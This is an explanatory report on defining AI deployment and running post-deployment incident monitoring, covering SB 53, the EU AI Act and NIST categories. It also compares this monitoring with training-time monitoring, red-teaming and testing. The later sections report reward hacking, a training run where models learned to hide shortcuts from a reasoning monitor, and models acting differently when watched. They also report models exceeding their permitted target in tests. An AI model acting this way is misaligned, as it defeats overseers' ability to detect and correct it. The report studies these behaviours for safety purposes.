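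Companies often release a model in stages, starting with a preview for selected organisations. Under SB 53, whether a preview counts as deployment can depend more on why the recipients have the model than on how many recipients there are. A developer has deployed a model if it gives a bank a preview to find flaws in the bank's own software, but not if it gives the same model to a government institute to measure the model's abilities. Some partners do both, so the developer has to decide which purpose is primary.

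In the EU, a preview can count as placing a model on the market even if it is free and limited to a few customers. If every partner is in the United States and uses the model only there, the developer has deployed it as California defines the term but has not yet placed it on the EU market. Under NIST's definition, deployment begins when the first partner uses the preview for real work, wherever that partner is.

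A developer can also try a new version on a small share of its existing users. Suppose a chat service with 50 million users sends 1 percent of them to the new version for a week. Half a million people then ask it ordinary questions and act on the answers. This is partial working operation, so the trial takes place in production even though it is also a test.

Applying SB 53's exception here would be a strained reading, though the developer might argue that it made the new version available mainly to evaluate it. The exception makes sense for testers who know what they have received, but the half a million users only wanted to use the product.

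In the EU, such a trial could qualify as testing in real-world conditions if it met all the Act's requirements. Real people would then be using a system that the developer had neither placed on the market nor put into service. The system could still injure someone during that week, which is a good reason for incident monitoring to follow NIST's definition here.

### Downloads and updates

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own machines. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer places the model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public site for download in the Union. The developer, not the site's owner, is the provider. SB 53 leads to a similar result because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying.

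A model's upload has a clear date, but each copy goes into operation only when someone starts using it for real work. A clinic in one country might start a year before a school in another, and the developer may never learn of either. The developer can still collect complaints and read news reports, but it has no logs of what the copies do.

People who download a model can also change it. The Commission would normally treat them as providers of a new version only if they used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵, more than almost anyone would use to adapt a model. Someone could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below that threshold.

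Frequent updates make it unclear what counts as the deployed model. For the Commission, a general-purpose model's life begins with its main training run, and any further development by its provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. A model that is updated weekly therefore remains one model with one date of placing on the market.

Some changes have legal consequences. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system more specifically, as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

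These rules are too coarse for an investigator. If an update on 4 May makes an assistant give wrong drug doses and another on 18 May accidentally fixes the fault, a complaint that arrives in June is hard to interpret unless the developer knows which version answered. A more useful approach is to treat the service as continuously deployed but record a separate start and end for each version, including those that change only the safeguards and not the weights. Next week's version can then be in testing while this week's is in production.

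### When use stops

SB 53's "deploy" and the EU's "placing on the market" describe how a model reaches other people. Neither term has a counterpart that marks when deployment ends. The AI Act does define two ways to reverse the process for AI systems. "Withdrawal" aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. "Recall" aims to get a system back from deployers who already have it, or at least to take it out of service or disable its use.

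The difference matters when a developer retires a model. When Anthropic retires a model, products that depend on Anthropic's servers lose access to it. But if another developer had installed its model on a factory's own computers, the factory could keep using it every day to schedule repairs after the developer retired it. New customers could no longer get the model, and the developer might have stopped fixing its faults, but by NIST's definition it would still be deployed.

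Such a model may need more attention than a current one. The factory's machines and procedures will change while the model does not, and the developer's staff may no longer read reports about it. If the developer has stopped monitoring, the factory is the only organisation that can notice a failure.

Reports can also arrive after all use has ended. A bank might switch off a loan-scoring system in June, and a rejected applicant might discover in September that it had misread her income. The incident happened during deployment, even though the bank learned of it later. The bank should therefore still accept and investigate complaints after the shutdown, and keep the records needed to investigate them.

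### A working definition

Working operation is the most suitable criterion for incident monitoring. Supply gives lawyers a clearer date, but it excludes most use by a developer's own staff and does not establish when use ends. Under the exposure criterion, a test can become a deployment by accident.

Deployment means putting a system into at least partial working operation, and production is the setting in which it does real work for real users. Users can include the developer's own employees. Work is real if somebody relies on the result for a purpose other than judging or improving the system. Each copy's deployment ends when nobody relies on that copy any longer. The model that finished training in March was therefore first deployed in April, when the engineers began to write code with it.

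It is not always easy to tell whether anyone relies on a system. A hospital might run a new dosing system in the background, comparing its suggestions with doctors' decisions but keeping the suggestions hidden. Nobody relies on them yet, so the system is not in production. But if a doctor asks to see a suggestion and follows it, the doctor is relying on the system, even if the hospital planned only a background trial.

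AI developers face a similar difficulty when a model helps to build its successor. An engineer who leaves a model to run training experiments overnight and uses the results the next morning is relying on it for real work. But that work is meant to improve an AI system, and if that system is the model itself, production and development become almost indistinguishable.

The definition also leaves out some serious events. If a model damages another company's computers during a security test, that still counts as testing rather than deployment, because nobody was relying on the model for real work.

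## What incident monitoring after deployment consists of

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for "any type of measurement" of a system in use, which would include counting how many people logged in. Incident monitoring needs a narrower definition. It is the repeated or continuous observation of an AI system in production to find, confirm and record incidents and near misses, with an agreed route from each finding to someone who can act on it.

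Incident monitoring means looking for harm repeatedly, so a one-off discovery does not count. A journalist who tries a bank's chatbot for an afternoon and gets a dangerous answer has found a problem but is not monitoring the chatbot. How often to look depends on how fast harm can spread. A bank might review a loan-scoring system once a month, but a chatbot with millions of users needs more frequent checks because it can hurt many people in an hour. Monitoring also has to be aimed at finding harm. An engineer who reads server logs to work out customers' bills will probably not notice harm, even if the same logs contain signs of it.

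It is easy to neglect how alerts will lead to a response. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. A company that stores thousands of alerts that nobody reads would satisfy Rao and colleagues' definition, because it is still measuring its system, but it will not prevent much harm. The EU's AI Act makes the response part of monitoring's purpose. It defines a provider's post-market monitoring system (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*) as collecting and reviewing experience of a system's use to identify "any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions".

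### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The last column gives invented examples about a bank with an AI assistant on its website.

| Category | What people measure | An incident it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The assistant quotes an old overdraft fee, and customers pay more than they expected |
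| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides a steady service | An outage prevents customers from blocking stolen cards |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether its output is clear and of high quality | A customer mistakes a guess about tax for professional advice and has to pay a fine |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | A fraudster persuades the assistant to reveal another customer's balance |
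| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | The assistant discourages loan applicants of one nationality |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | The assistant is too encouraging, and many customers borrow slightly more than they can afford |

Incident monitoring covers all six categories, because an event in any of them can do harm. The people responsible for it therefore need information from teams that may rarely talk to one another. For example, the engineers who look after the servers will record a two-hour outage but may never hear that a thief emptied a customer's account during it.

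The last row is the hardest to cover. Rao and colleagues cite the problem of harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. No customer would complain that the assistant had made them borrow 3 percent too much. The bank could discover this harm only by comparing the debts of customers who used the assistant with those of similar customers who did not. It would also need to decide in advance that a bad result counts as a finding.

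### Activities that resemble it

Performance monitoring tracks averages, such as the share of questions an assistant answers correctly, and drift monitoring looks for changes since launch. If the bank's assistant falls from 97 to 95 percent accuracy, the bank should find out why, even if nobody has been harmed. Incident monitoring looks for single events, which may have little or no effect on the average. One disastrous answer among a million good ones lowers accuracy by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Both activities are harder because the correct answers needed for comparison often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

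Usage statistics describe what people do with a system. Anthropic's tool Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot definitively establish why a user asked for something. A rise in questions about medicine doses could come from nursing students or from people thinking of harming themselves. Statistics can still help monitors decide where to look. As one workshop participant pointed out, the stakes change if the users are children or doctors.

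Real-time blocking stops a single request. A filter can block an attempt to obtain a password in a fraction of a second, and nobody needs to know about it. The blocking becomes part of monitoring if the system records it and someone later notices that the same account tried 300 different wordings. The same classifier (a program that sorts text into types) can be used for both, though it may need different settings because a false alarm from a filter denies a user a legitimate answer, while a false alarm in monitoring takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

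An audit checks a system or an organisation against a set of requirements at a chosen time. It can also cover the monitoring itself. For example, an auditor could plant a fake harmful conversation in the bank's records and measure how long it takes anyone to react.

Incident response begins once someone has confirmed an event, and it involves containing the damage, repairing the fault and telling the people affected. Those who monitor the system refer the event to the responders and later check whether the repair worked. In a small company, the same person may do both jobs in one afternoon.

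### From the first signal to a new test

An invented case can illustrate each step of incident monitoring. Criminals send text messages in a bank's name, and worried customers ask the bank's AI assistant whether the messages are genuine. The assistant wrongly tells some customers that they are.

Signals of an incident can come from inside or outside the bank. A classifier might flag conversations in which a customer pastes a suspicious link. Logs record what the customer asked, which version of the assistant answered and what it did next, although engineers may have to piece the sequence together from many machines. A customer who has lost money may complain, an outside researcher may find the fault while comparing chatbots, or a journalist may interview a victim.

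Each of these signals misses some incidents. Participants in NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to reply. People will not report a problem if they do not know they can. Researchers may not know where to send a finding, and one participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. News coverage favours dramatic events. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that a model might behave differently when it detects monitoring. That could mislead a classifier but would not change evidence of harm outside the system, such as a victim's bank statement, which is a good reason to collect several kinds of signal.

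**Detection** is the step in which a person or program connects the signals to a possible event. A single alert may be enough, or the bank may set a threshold, such as five complaints about fake messages in one day. A threshold is useful only if the bank knows how many complaints are normal, since five in a day would be unusual if it usually receives four a week but not if it usually receives 20 in a morning.

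During triage, a reviewer discards a conversation in which the customer was only quoting a news story, merges three complaints about the same message, and forwards the rest. To confirm the harm, the bank can check its payment records for customers who sent money to the criminals.

**Severity rating.** The bank then rates the incident by how much harm has occurred, how many people it affected, and whether it can be reversed. The rating should also reflect the harm that could still happen. One €200 loss that the bank refunds the same day looks minor, but the assistant is still giving the same answer to everyone who asks. Near misses have caused no harm, so their rating depends entirely on what could happen next.

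**Response.** The bank could stop the assistant from judging messages, contact everyone who received the wrong answer and block payments to the criminals' account. Someone needs the authority to do these things at any hour, because detecting the fraud at midnight helps very little if the only manager who can switch off the feature is asleep.

**Report.** The bank records what happened and may have to inform the developer, a regulator or both. It can also send the case to a public database. Workshop participants complained that companies have little incentive to report. Rao and colleagues write that each incident database uses its own criteria.

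**Feedback.** Finally, the bank adds the criminals' messages to the tests that every new version of the assistant must pass. It should also compare the old test results with the assistant's performance in use. If the assistant recognised 99 percent of fake messages in testing but only 80 percent in use, the test messages were too easy, and adding a few more similar ones would not help.

### Why rare harms bring so many false alarms

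Reviewers can read only a tiny share of the conversations in a large service, so they depend on classifiers to choose which ones to read. Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful conversations a day. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them produces 90 true alerts and misses 10.

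The same classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. There are 9,999,900 of these, so it produces about 10,000 false alarms. The reviewers receive about 10,090 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 is real. Reading them at five minutes each would take 840 hours, which is a day's work for 105 people.

A second check can reduce the number of alerts. For example, a slower, more capable model could read only the flagged conversations, catching 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, 81 of the 90 true alerts remain, along with 100 of the 10,000 false alarms.

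| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Total | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | about 100 | about 181 | 45% |

Two people could read 181 alerts in a day. The price is that the two checks together miss 19 harmful conversations instead of 10.

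Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because two language models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. If 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms were crime stories that users were writing, and the second model also mistook them all for real plans, it would pass on those 2,000 plus 1 percent of the other 8,000. The reviewers would get 2,080 false alarms with their 81 true alerts, so fewer than 4 percent of the alerts would be real. A second check of a different kind, such as a search for complaints from the same users, is less likely to share the first one's weaknesses.

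The ratio of false alarms to real cases is also much worse for rarer harms. If only 1 conversation in 10 million were harmful, there would be one a day. The two checks would still send the reviewers about 100 false alarms a day, and would miss the harmful conversation about one day in five.

It is also hard to find out whether a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful conversations. Reading a random sample hardly helps. If 100 out of 10 million conversations a day are harmful, someone who read 1,000 a day would expect to find a harmful one only every 100 days. The developer could instead collect harmful conversations that people complained about and check how many the classifier had flagged. But people may complain mostly about obvious harms, which are easier for the classifier to catch, so this method could overestimate the share it catches.

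Workshop participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and some expected monitoring to cost even more for agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps.

### What developers and deployers can each see

The bank in these examples probably did not build its own model. If it buys access from a developer, each company sees a different part of an incident. The developer processes every question and answer on its servers, so it may notice the same fraud at six banks at once. But it does not know which of the banks' customers lost money, and it may have promised its business customers not to keep or read their conversations. The bank knows its customers and their losses, but it sees only its own conversations and may not know what the developer recently changed. A cloud company may run the model for both of them and see another part of the incident.

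Sharing information is difficult because logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent. Removing names may not be enough, since the times and details of what a user did can identify that person. Some use is also almost invisible to employers. If a bank clerk pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot through a personal account, the bank cannot see this, and the clerk looks like any other user to the developer.

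One workshop participant asked when people should report problems up the chain and when they should report them down it. There is no general answer yet, so the two companies have to settle it in their contract. At a minimum, the contract should name a contact on each side, set a time limit, and require each report to include the time, the model version and what happened to the customer. The developer should also have to tell the bank about faults it discovers elsewhere, since the bank could otherwise spend weeks investigating a problem the developer already understands.

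### Three faults in Claude's service

In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some answers from Anthropic's model Claude worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail. The company reports no injuries and uses "incident" as software engineers do, to mean any serious disruption of a service. The case is still a good illustration of how difficult it can be to trace a complaint to its cause.

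The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

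The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of server. Claude sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or made obvious errors in computer code. The third fault came from new code that Anthropic installed on 25 or 26 August (its account gives both dates). The code exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, but the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

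Users were the first to notice and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It corrected that fault, which was in routing, on 4 September, 30 days after it started, but the correction had not reached all customers on Amazon's cloud platform when the postmortem came out. On 2 September it reversed the change behind the second fault, which had lasted eight days. For the third, it reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug.

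An invented example shows why the early complaints were so hard to interpret. If users normally give a thumbs-down to 2 percent of answers, and a misrouted request doubles that chance to 4 percent, a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests raises the overall rate to only 2.016 percent. A small change in who is using the service that day could easily hide the difference. Even if the fault affected 16 percent of requests, the overall rate would rise only to 2.32 percent. Comparing the servers with one another would have revealed the fault much sooner than watching the average, if someone had recorded which server gave each answer.

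Anthropic's own checks did not find the problem either. The company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to a small group of users first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company also had no clear way to match complaints with its recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change that made the first fault worse, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

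The public learned about the scale of the problem gradually. In *Anthropic status*, a blog post of 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a company notice that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The later figure of 16 percent is consistent with this because it covers only the worst hour, but heavy users could learn little from a monthly average about how the fault had affected them. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company kept monitoring for several days after dealing with the known causes and closed the case on 17 September.

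Anthropic then developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters before new code goes live, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. This account comes from the company itself, but it is fairly credible because it includes embarrassing details. It also supports monitoring several kinds of signal, since users complained early but their reports did not reveal the cause, while the internal tests were too noisy and missed the decline that users were reporting.

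### Legal duties in the European Union

The main reporting laws don't cover faults like these unless they lead to serious harm. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, based on a written plan (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, the European Commission's online copy). Waiting for complaints would therefore not be enough. Deployers may supply some of the data, but providers do not have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement bodies.

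The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

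Sources differ on when these duties begin. The law firm White & Case writes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the July 2026 postponement was limited to Chapter III of the Act, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the dates when incident reporting begins in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

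The wording of the law supports both. When the European Union amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, it postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since then. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, which does not yet apply. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. A company that sells a recruitment system today therefore has no duty to report under Article 73. In practice, the duties begin on the Latvian bank's dates: December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028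 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the exemption for older systems, a company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to monitor it under Article 72. According to the amending regulation's introduction, the exemption also covers further copies of the same model sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months to use it before the first of the two dates.

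Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. The EU postponed these duties along with the rest of Section 3 of Chapter III.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office without undue delay. The article is part of Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

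Article 55 does not say how many days "undue delay" allows, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under its Commitment 9, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. Measure 3.5 of the code covers monitoring after release and suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels,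 paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse.

### Deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also explain in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, sets a 72-hour reporting limit and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

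| Rule | Who must report | Time limit for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | No practical effect before December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
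| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | In force |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, a developer that hardly monitors its system will learn of fewer incidents, and learn of them later, without missing any deadline. Article 72 addresses this weakness by making it a duty to look for problems. SB 53 relies more on public scrutiny, since outsiders can read a large developer's framework and criticise it if the section on finding incidents lacks detail.

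Quick repairs can also conflict with a proper investigation. Article 73 forbids a provider from investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. Engineers who find a dangerous fault will want to replace the faulty version within minutes. They can do so and still preserve the evidence if they keep an exact copy of that version, its settings and the relevant logs, which is much easier if they have prepared in advance.

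## How it differs from training-time monitoring, red-teaming and pre-deployment testing

Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI assistant tells someone that it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. If the assistant gives this answer during training, a grading program gives it a low score and the training software adjusts the model. If a red-teamer gets the assistant to give this answer, they write a report. In a test of 500 questions before release, the answer counts as one mistake. But if a customer gets the answer after release and takes both drugs, she may end up in hospital.

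An exchange could have identical wording in all four cases, but the cases differ in the purpose of the exchange, the people exposed to it and what the developer can conclude from it.

| | Training-time monitoring | Red-teaming | Pre-deployment testing | Post-deployment incident monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model learning what we want it to learn? | Can someone make the system fail? | How able and how safe is this version on our tests? | Has the system harmed anyone, or nearly done so? |
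| Who chooses the inputs | The developer, through its training tasks | Testers looking for weak points | Testers working to a plan | Users, and anyone whose text reaches the system |
| Safeguards | Usually off | On or off, depending on the target | Off to measure the model, on to measure the product | Usually on |
| Who can be hurt | Normally only the developer | Normally only the testers and the developer | Normally only the testers and the developer | Users and people who never chose to use the system |
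| What a finding proves | The run is teaching the model something unwanted | This failure is possible | The system fails this often on these inputs | This failure happened in real use |
| What people do about it | Change the run, go back to a snapshot or stop | Close the gap and keep the attack as a test | Release, delay or add safeguards | Contain the harm, help those affected, report and repair |

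### Watching a model that is still changing

In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When scores rise, engineers still have to find out why. A coding model may have learned to write better programs, or to recognise the grader's test cases and print the expected answers, a form of cheating called reward hacking.

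Scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so engineers also read the reasoning a model writes as it works. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, describes using one language model to check another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking in coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one, o3-mini.

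Developers can also add the monitor to the training reward, lowering the model's score whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut. The same paper reports that this could produce more capable and better-behaved models if the penalty influenced training only lightly. The danger is that a model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts instead of taking fewer of them.

Google ran into this danger by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts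 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, it left 112 unmentioned. If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end and left about 459 unmentioned, four times as many. An engineer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

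In a comparable run without this access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, because the run was small. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

The fault was serious because people use written reasoning to check models long after training ends. For example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's full reasoning. A model that has learned to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning would be harder to monitor in production.

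The fault in Google's model was not a post-deployment incident, because nobody was relying on the model's solutions. If Google had released a model with this fault, the fault would have been a hazard. It would have become an incident if, for example, a hospital had installed a program that the model had written to pass its tests but that failed on real patients' records.

The remedies also differ. During training, engineers can stop the grader from seeing the reasoning and restart from an earlier snapshot of the weights. After release, the developer can add a safeguard or restore an older version, but neither will undo what a customer has already done with a bad answer.

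Findings from training can also go out of date quickly because the model's weights keep changing. A model that cheats one day may have stopped a few days later, or may have found another way to cheat. The developer therefore has to check the finished model again, even if the engineers dealt with every problem they saw during training.

### Provoking failures on purpose

Suppose a red-teamer tries 400 wordings on the pharmacy's assistant, and three of them produce the answer about ibuprofen. The developer now knows that the assistant can give this answer and has three examples to study. The 0.75 percent success rate doesn't measure how often customers will get bad advice, because the tester chose wordings that seemed likely to work, dropped the ones that failed and built on the ones that came close. A more skilful tester might have succeeded 30 times.

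Customers word their questions differently from the tester, so their failure rate could be far lower. It could also be far higher if a common phrase such as "can I take something for my back" triggers the fault.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that failures on prompts chosen to be difficult poorly predict failures in ordinary use. They studied OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set drawn from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after the release of a new model. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about what would be expected by chance. A method that used a random sample of ordinary conversations was right in 12.

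The comparison covers only thirteen cases and uses a fixed set of prompts rather than a person actively looking for weaknesses. It is still relevant to red-teaming, which also collects inputs that make a model fail. Inputs selected this way are useful for finding faults but unreliable for estimating how common those faults are.

Random samples will seldom contain a determined attacker. A criminal may spend weeks searching for a one-in-a-billion sentence, one the average customer would never type, that would get a model to give instructions for a weapon. For this reason, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the sampling method as a complement to red-teaming and not a replacement.

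The red-teamer who obtains the ibuprofen answer knows that it is wrong and has no intention of following it. The same answer can lead to an incident when a customer receives it, because she asked without knowing the right answer and may follow the advice. After an incident, the pharmacy therefore also has to find the customer, warn her doctor if necessary, and search its logs for others who received the same advice.

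A red-team report can also lead to such a search. The report shows only that a failure is possible, so if the tester attacked the version that customers are using, the pharmacy should check its logs for signs that any of them have already encountered it.

### Measuring a model without its safeguards

If a filter blocks a question about pathogens, testers who ask that question learn about the filter but little about what the model could answer without it. The developer may later loosen the filter, a criminal may get around it, and a thief who copies the weights will have the model without it. Testers therefore often measure a model's abilities with the safeguards off, then test the safeguards separately.

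Current safety reports separate tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one part on the model's capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and another on safeguards. Google separates elicitation (drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible) from tests of how well the model's safeguards cover dangerous requests and withstand attacks.

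OpenAI used a test of this kind to compare two of its models in September 2026. It built the test after the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's announcement of the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test of whether a model working on hard hacking problems leaves a honeypot, or planted bait, alone.

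The 48 percent is how often Sol went too far without its usual safeguards, on tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke this behavior. Estimating how often it did so for customers would require two more numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the production safeguards stopped 95 percent of these attempts, and that one customer task in 10,000 was equally likely to provoke them. Sol would go too far in 2.4 percent of those tasks, or 2.4 of every million tasks overall. A service that handled 10 million tasks a day would still have 24 cases a day.

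OpenAI could test the complete product to estimate how many attempts the safeguards stop, but it would have to observe real use, or recordings of it, to learn how often customers set such tasks.

A product can also be more dangerous than the model inside it. The pharmacy's model might correctly warn against combining ibuprofen and warfarin, but the pharmacy could connect it to outdated leaflets that lack this warning and instruct it to follow them. A test of the model alone would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the leaflets and instructions the pharmacy added.

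The advantage of testing before release is that the developer can act before anyone is hurt. If 20 of the 500 answers in the pharmacy's test are dangerous, the chain can delay the launch and lose only time.

### A rule for mixed methods

Some methods test a model that nobody uses yet on real users' data, or try an invented attack on a service that millions of people use. None of the release date, the source of the inputs or the software that grades the answers is a reliable way to classify these methods.

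A better rule is to ask whether the system was doing real work for somebody when it was observed. If it was, and the observer is repeatedly looking for harm, the activity is post-deployment incident monitoring. If the system produced the output only so that someone could judge, attack or train the system, the activity is testing, red-teaming or training-time monitoring, even if it happens years after release.

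### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most instructive mixed method because it applies the same measurements to a model before and after release. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer.

An automated auditor searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. Other programs count the known kinds, and the team uses the counts as forecasts of what will happen after release. After release, the team runs the same programs on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

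The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

By the rule, the replay is a pre-deployment test. Real people asked the questions, but the older model had already answered them. If the new model tells a simulated customer to take ibuprofen with warfarin, only a grader will read the advice.

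The measurement after release is monitoring, because users received those answers, but it is not quite incident monitoring. The team automatically removed identifying information from the conversations and reported only overall rates. This protects users' privacy, but a reviewer who found dangerous advice in the data could not warn the person who received it. The rates also measure misbehaviour rather than harm, and most bad answers probably hurt nobody.

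The forecasts were fairly good, typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised its forecasts before looking at the real results, although it had updated its method after the model's release.

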